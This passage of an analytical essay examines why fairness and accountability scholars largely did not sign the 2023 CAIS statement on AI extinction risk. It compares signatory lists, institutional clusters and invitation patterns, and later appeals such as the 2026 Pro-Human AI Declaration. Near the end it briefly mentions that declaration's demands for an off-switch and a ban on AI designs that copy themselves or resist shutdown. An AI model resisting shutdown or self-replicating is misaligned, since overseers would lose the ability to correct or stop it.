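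The organisers also had different rules about whose names to publish. FAccT let people sign through a link, and its list includes an illustrator, several students and about a dozen people who gave no affiliation. Someone helping CAIS said on an online forum that it published only signatories above a certain bar, because the organisers thought this would give the list more authority. A doctoral student in fairness research could therefore have signed the CAIS statement without appearing on its list. But the bar does not explain the absence of professors well, since CAIS published the name of an assistant professor of health and exercise science.

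### How the signatures travelled

People often sign a petition because a colleague sends it to them. Hendrycks spent about a month approaching people in a planned order. An organiser who works this way will reach his acquaintances and their acquaintances before he reaches researchers in a field he has little contact with.

Signatories on both lists cluster in particular institutions. The table shows how many people listed each institution as an affiliation. Data & Society is a New York institute that studies the social effects of technology.

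| Institution | CAIS list, displayed names | FAccT list |
|---|---|---|
| University of Toronto | 15 | 3 |
| University of Michigan | 2 | 9 |
| Carnegie Mellon University | 3 | 8 |
| Data & Society | 0 | 7 |

Conitzer, at Carnegie Mellon, is the only person in the table who signed both. Hinton is an emeritus professor at Toronto and may have persuaded some of his colleagues there that the risk was real. But clusters like these would also appear if people with similar opinions at different universities had received different emails.

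Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 40% of both safety researchers and fairness scholars agree with the CAIS sentence, and that everyone who agrees will sign if asked. An organiser who writes to 200 safety researchers and 20 fairness scholars gets 80 signatures from the first group and 8 from the second. Someone who saw only the list might conclude that safety researchers were ten times as worried, although the same share of each group agreed with the sentence.

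A lack of invitations better explains why few fairness and accountability scholars were on the list on the morning of 30 May than why few are on it today. CAIS put a public form on its page, so scholars who had not been approached could add their names after the release. By then, however, they would have read headlines about extinction and seen that Altman had signed, and several prominent people in their field had already attacked the statement. Because the list includes only people who agreed to sign, CAIS could help settle the matter by publishing the names of those it approached, or at least how many came from each field.

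### Disbelief and priorities

Some of the scholars who did not sign stated their reasons clearly in public. Bender and Whittaker did not believe the warning, while Narayanan and Lazar considered other harms more urgent. None of these objections depends on whether CAIS had asked the four to sign.

Others in the field did not necessarily have the same reasons for not signing. Bender, Whittaker and Margaret Mitchell are also missing from the FAccT list, although that statement called for the kind of policy they wanted. Their absence does not mean they oppose audits of AI systems. They may have been busy, disliked the wording or never received the link. A scholar who said nothing about the CAIS statement could have left it unsigned for equally ordinary reasons.

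Alondra Nelson, a sociologist and former acting director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy under President Biden, took future dangers seriously but appears only on the FAccT list. According to VentureBeat, after sharing the FAccT statement on Twitter, she cited the view of a working group at the Institute for Advanced Study, where she is a professor. The group thought that both present harms and "uncertain hazards and risks on the horizon" deserved urgent attention. Someone with that view could have signed the CAIS sentence without contradicting herself.

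Nelson later co-sponsored another declaration with Bengio. GZERO Media's *Global researchers sign new pact to make AI a “global public good”* reports that officials from CAIS, IBM and Alibaba also signed it. Unlike the 2023 statement, it committed its signatories to human rights, privacy, fairness and dignity throughout the life of an AI system. Nelson was evidently willing to appear beside Bengio, CAIS and large companies when the text also covered these subjects. This suggests that the wording of the 2023 statement, or the lack of an invitation, mattered more to her than disbelief in extinction risk or who else signed. But she is only one person, and she may have had a reason she never mentioned.

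The ten people who signed both texts must have found them compatible, but we can't tell why from their signatures alone. Krueger had been campaigning for public attention to extinction and could endorse work on present harms as well. Kasirzadeh's theory of accumulating catastrophe would give her a good reason to sign both, but she published it in 2024, so we can't assume it was her reason in June 2023.

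### Executives and Gebru's departure from Google

A scholar might fully agree with the Center for AI Safety's statement and still refuse to help Altman publicise it. Hassabis, Altman and Amodei are the third, fourth and fifth names on the Center's page, directly below Hinton and Bengio. Anyone who signed after the release knew she was adding her name to theirs. People whom Hendrycks approached early in the month may not have known which executives would sign, so this reason applies best to those who decided late.

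Fairness scholars were willing to appear beside company employees. The FAccT list includes six people from Google or Google DeepMind, two from Microsoft Research and two from Salesforce. Whittaker objected specifically to a warning from people who had the power to stop the work, which a staff researcher at Google does not have.

Some of the best-known critics had also fallen out with Google, their former employer. In late 2020 a Google manager told Gebru to withdraw the "Stochastic Parrots" paper or remove the names of its Google authors. Gebru set conditions for removing her name and said that if Google did not meet them, she would arrange a date to leave. In December Google told her it was accepting her resignation immediately, but Gebru said it had fired her. In February 2021 the company dismissed Mitchell, who had led the Ethical AI team with Gebru, and put Marian Croak in charge of its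 work on responsible AI.

The dispute gave Gebru a personal reason to doubt that Google was sincere about the dangers of its products. She had helped write a paper about the harms of large language models, and Google had tried to keep its name off the paper. Two and a half years later, Croak and the head of Google DeepMind signed a warning about a danger that no existing product posed. Whittaker, whom Google had pushed out in 2019, had a similar reason for distrust.

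The job losses at Google also affected researchers elsewhere. FAccT had accepted Google's money since its first meeting in 2018, but its organisers suspended the company's sponsorship in March 2021. Researchers who had never worked at Google might well have remembered this when they saw the names on the CAIS list. They might also have remembered the quarrel with safety campaigners over the pause letter two months earlier.

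Still, distrust cannot explain every absence. Gebru's name appears near those of Google employees on the FAccT list, so she had not refused all association with them. Most of the other 250 signatories had no known quarrel with the company. The explanations also overlap. Whittaker disbelieved the warning, distrusted the executives and had lost her job at Google. Any one of these would have been enough to keep her from signing, so it is impossible to tell from her absence alone which mattered most to her.

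### What Schneier's signature revealed

The signatures are almost as hard to interpret as the absences. Schneier signed without believing that AI could cause extinction. He had understood the statement to mean that AI was "a risk worth taking seriously, but not something to panic over".

He had been thinking about a talk he had given a few weeks earlier at a computer security conference, in which he argued that humanity was becoming too powerful for its systems of government and named AI alongside synthetic biology, nuclear weapons and the internet. In a 2018 book he had called the fear of AI "a mirror of our own society" and said he worried less about AI than about the technologies that led to it. He worried about robots because they act on the physical world and are open to what security engineers call class breaks, in which one flaw lets an attacker defeat every machine of the same type.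 A criminal who found such a flaw in one model of driverless car could take control of every car of that model. Most people would not associate that kind of disaster with the word "extinction".

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and expects superhuman AI to kill everyone unless people stop it, signed the same sentence. He told Fast Company that it was "a tent large enough to include me" because it would sound true both to people who thought the problem was more or less under control and to people who thought catastrophe was the default outcome.

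Schneier's writing puts him closer to Narayanan than to Yudkowsky, but a reader who had only the list of signatories would group him with Yudkowsky. Schneier agreed with the essay that Narayanan co-wrote, and differed from Narayanan mainly in having signed the statement before thinking carefully about one of its words. CAIS's verification of signatures can show that Schneier signed, but not what he believed he was signing.

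A missing signature is also weak evidence of what someone believes. If a man who thinks AI poses no risk of extinction could sign, a fairness scholar who thinks the risk is small could easily be absent from the list. We would learn far more about opinions in both fields by surveying people for a probability and a ranking than by comparing names.

### Appeals without the companies

Later appeals differed in both their wording and the organisers' choice of partners, so they offer a rough test of the explanations. The Future of Life Institute, which had written the pause letter, organised two of them.

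In October 2025 the institute published the *Statement on Superintelligence*, which called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. Bengio and Hinton signed, as they had in 2023. Most of the other early signatories the institute publicised were from outside AI, including the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, the former Irish president Mary Robinson and Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist. None of those it publicised headed a leading AI developer. A prohibition would hurt such companies, whereas the CAIS sentence did not require them to do anything.

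The second appeal, *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), came out on 4 March 2026. Its organisers drafted its 33 principles at a series of workshops and completed them after a meeting in New Orleans that January. Nguyen (2026), in *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance*, reports that about 90 people attended and that nobody knew who else was coming until they walked in. They included church leaders, trade unionists, progressive organisers and conservative media figures. Nobody from the AI industry was invited. Emilia Javorsky of the Future of Life Institute called this "a very deliberate design choice", because she had seen corporate interests come to dominate other meetings.

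The institute had worked differently in 2017, when it drew up an earlier set of principles at a conference in Asilomar, California, with support from Altman, Hassabis and Musk. Anthony Aguirre, one of the institute's founders, told Nguyen that former colleagues now ran large corporations that were racing one another and putting their shareholders ahead of safety. Safety campaigners were now making a complaint that Whittaker had already made in 2023.

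Much of the declaration answers objections that critics had raised against the CAIS statement.

| Critics' objection in 2023 | What the 2026 declaration demands |
|---|---|
| Companies were shaping their own regulation | AI companies should have no "undue influence" over the rules that govern them |
| Executives were shifting the blame to future machines | Developers should be legally liable for defects and inadequate safety controls, and some executives should face criminal penalties |
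| A few companies would gain more power | There should be no AI monopolies, government bailouts or exemptions from oversight |
| The warning left out workers | AI's economic benefits should be shared broadly, and changes to work should have democratic support |
| The warning left out civil rights | People should keep their privacy, free speech and control over their personal data |

The last two answers are incomplete. The principles on work mainly cover replacement and the sharing of wealth, and do not cover pay and conditions for the people who label data. The main text never mentions discrimination, the subject that fairness research began with. The AFL-CIO Tech Institute, part of the American labour movement, endorsed the declaration and added a supplement on collective bargaining and civil rights. The American Federation of Teachers and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA also endorsed it.

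The declaration still includes the demand that worries safety researchers most, a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. It also calls for an off-switch for powerful systems and a ban on designs that would let AI copy itself or resist shutdown.

### What Whittaker's endorsement shows

Meredith Whittaker endorsed the declaration. Hardin (2026) named her in the Future of Life Institute's release-day announcement, *“This is What it Means to be Pro-Human” Declares Broad Coalition*. Her name appears alongside those of at least a dozen of the institute's staff, three CAIS employees and Malo Bourgon of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. She was evidently willing to join people who fear extinction, at least for a text like this one.

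Her endorsement does not show that she had come to share their fear. The Future of Life Institute describes the signatories as agreeing with "the spirit of" the principles, so a signatory could have reservations about particular points. Someone who thinks superintelligence will never arrive loses nothing by supporting a ban on it, and might welcome one because a company that could not legally build superintelligence would find it harder to raise money by promising it.

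The best-fitting explanation is that she objected in 2023 to the executives and to a warning that required nothing of them, whereas in 2026 the organisers excluded the industry and asked for limits on its power. But too much changed at once for this to be certain. The new text covered work, privacy and liability as well as superintelligence, and it did not rank them, so someone who had merely thought extinction a lower priority could sign it just as easily. Over nearly three years, AI had also become much more capable, and the American government had become friendlier to the companies. To isolate the effect of the executives' names, an organiser would have to show similar people the same text with and without those names.

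The executives' names were probably not the main obstacle for the whole field, since more of its members would then have endorsed the declaration, as Whittaker did. Gebru, Buolamwini, Raji, Birhane, Bender and Narayanan are not among the endorsers listed first on the declaration's page. The only people from the FAccT list who are among them are Hadfield-Menell, Krueger and Yampolskiy, all safety researchers who had also signed the CAIS statement.

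However, fairness and accountability scholars could also have had reasons not to sign the declaration. A scholar of racial discrimination might be as unwilling to appear beside Bannon as beside Altman. She might also distrust the Future of Life Institute, which the "Stochastic Parrots" authors had criticised as longtermist, or object that the main text left out her subject. Max Tegmark personally invited the participants who spoke to Nguyen, so invitations may again have determined much of the list. Although executives were kept out of the drafting, the declaration's page now names at least one, Mustafa Suleyman, who signed the CAIS statement as chief executive of Inflection AI.

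The organisers had practical reasons to write a broader text. The Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing specialists who work on AI safety and endorsed the declaration, found that the public ranks existential risk lowest among its concerns about AI, below job losses and damage to human relationships (Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). The same article describes popular anger at AI companies as a new opportunity for safety advocates. In a poll of 1,004 likely voters published with the declaration, 72% thought AI companies should be legally responsible for harms and 69% wanted superintelligence prohibited until someone proved it safe. Combining the two demands could attract people who cared about only one. Whittaker's views may have changed less between 2023 and 2026 than the text the organisers asked people to sign.
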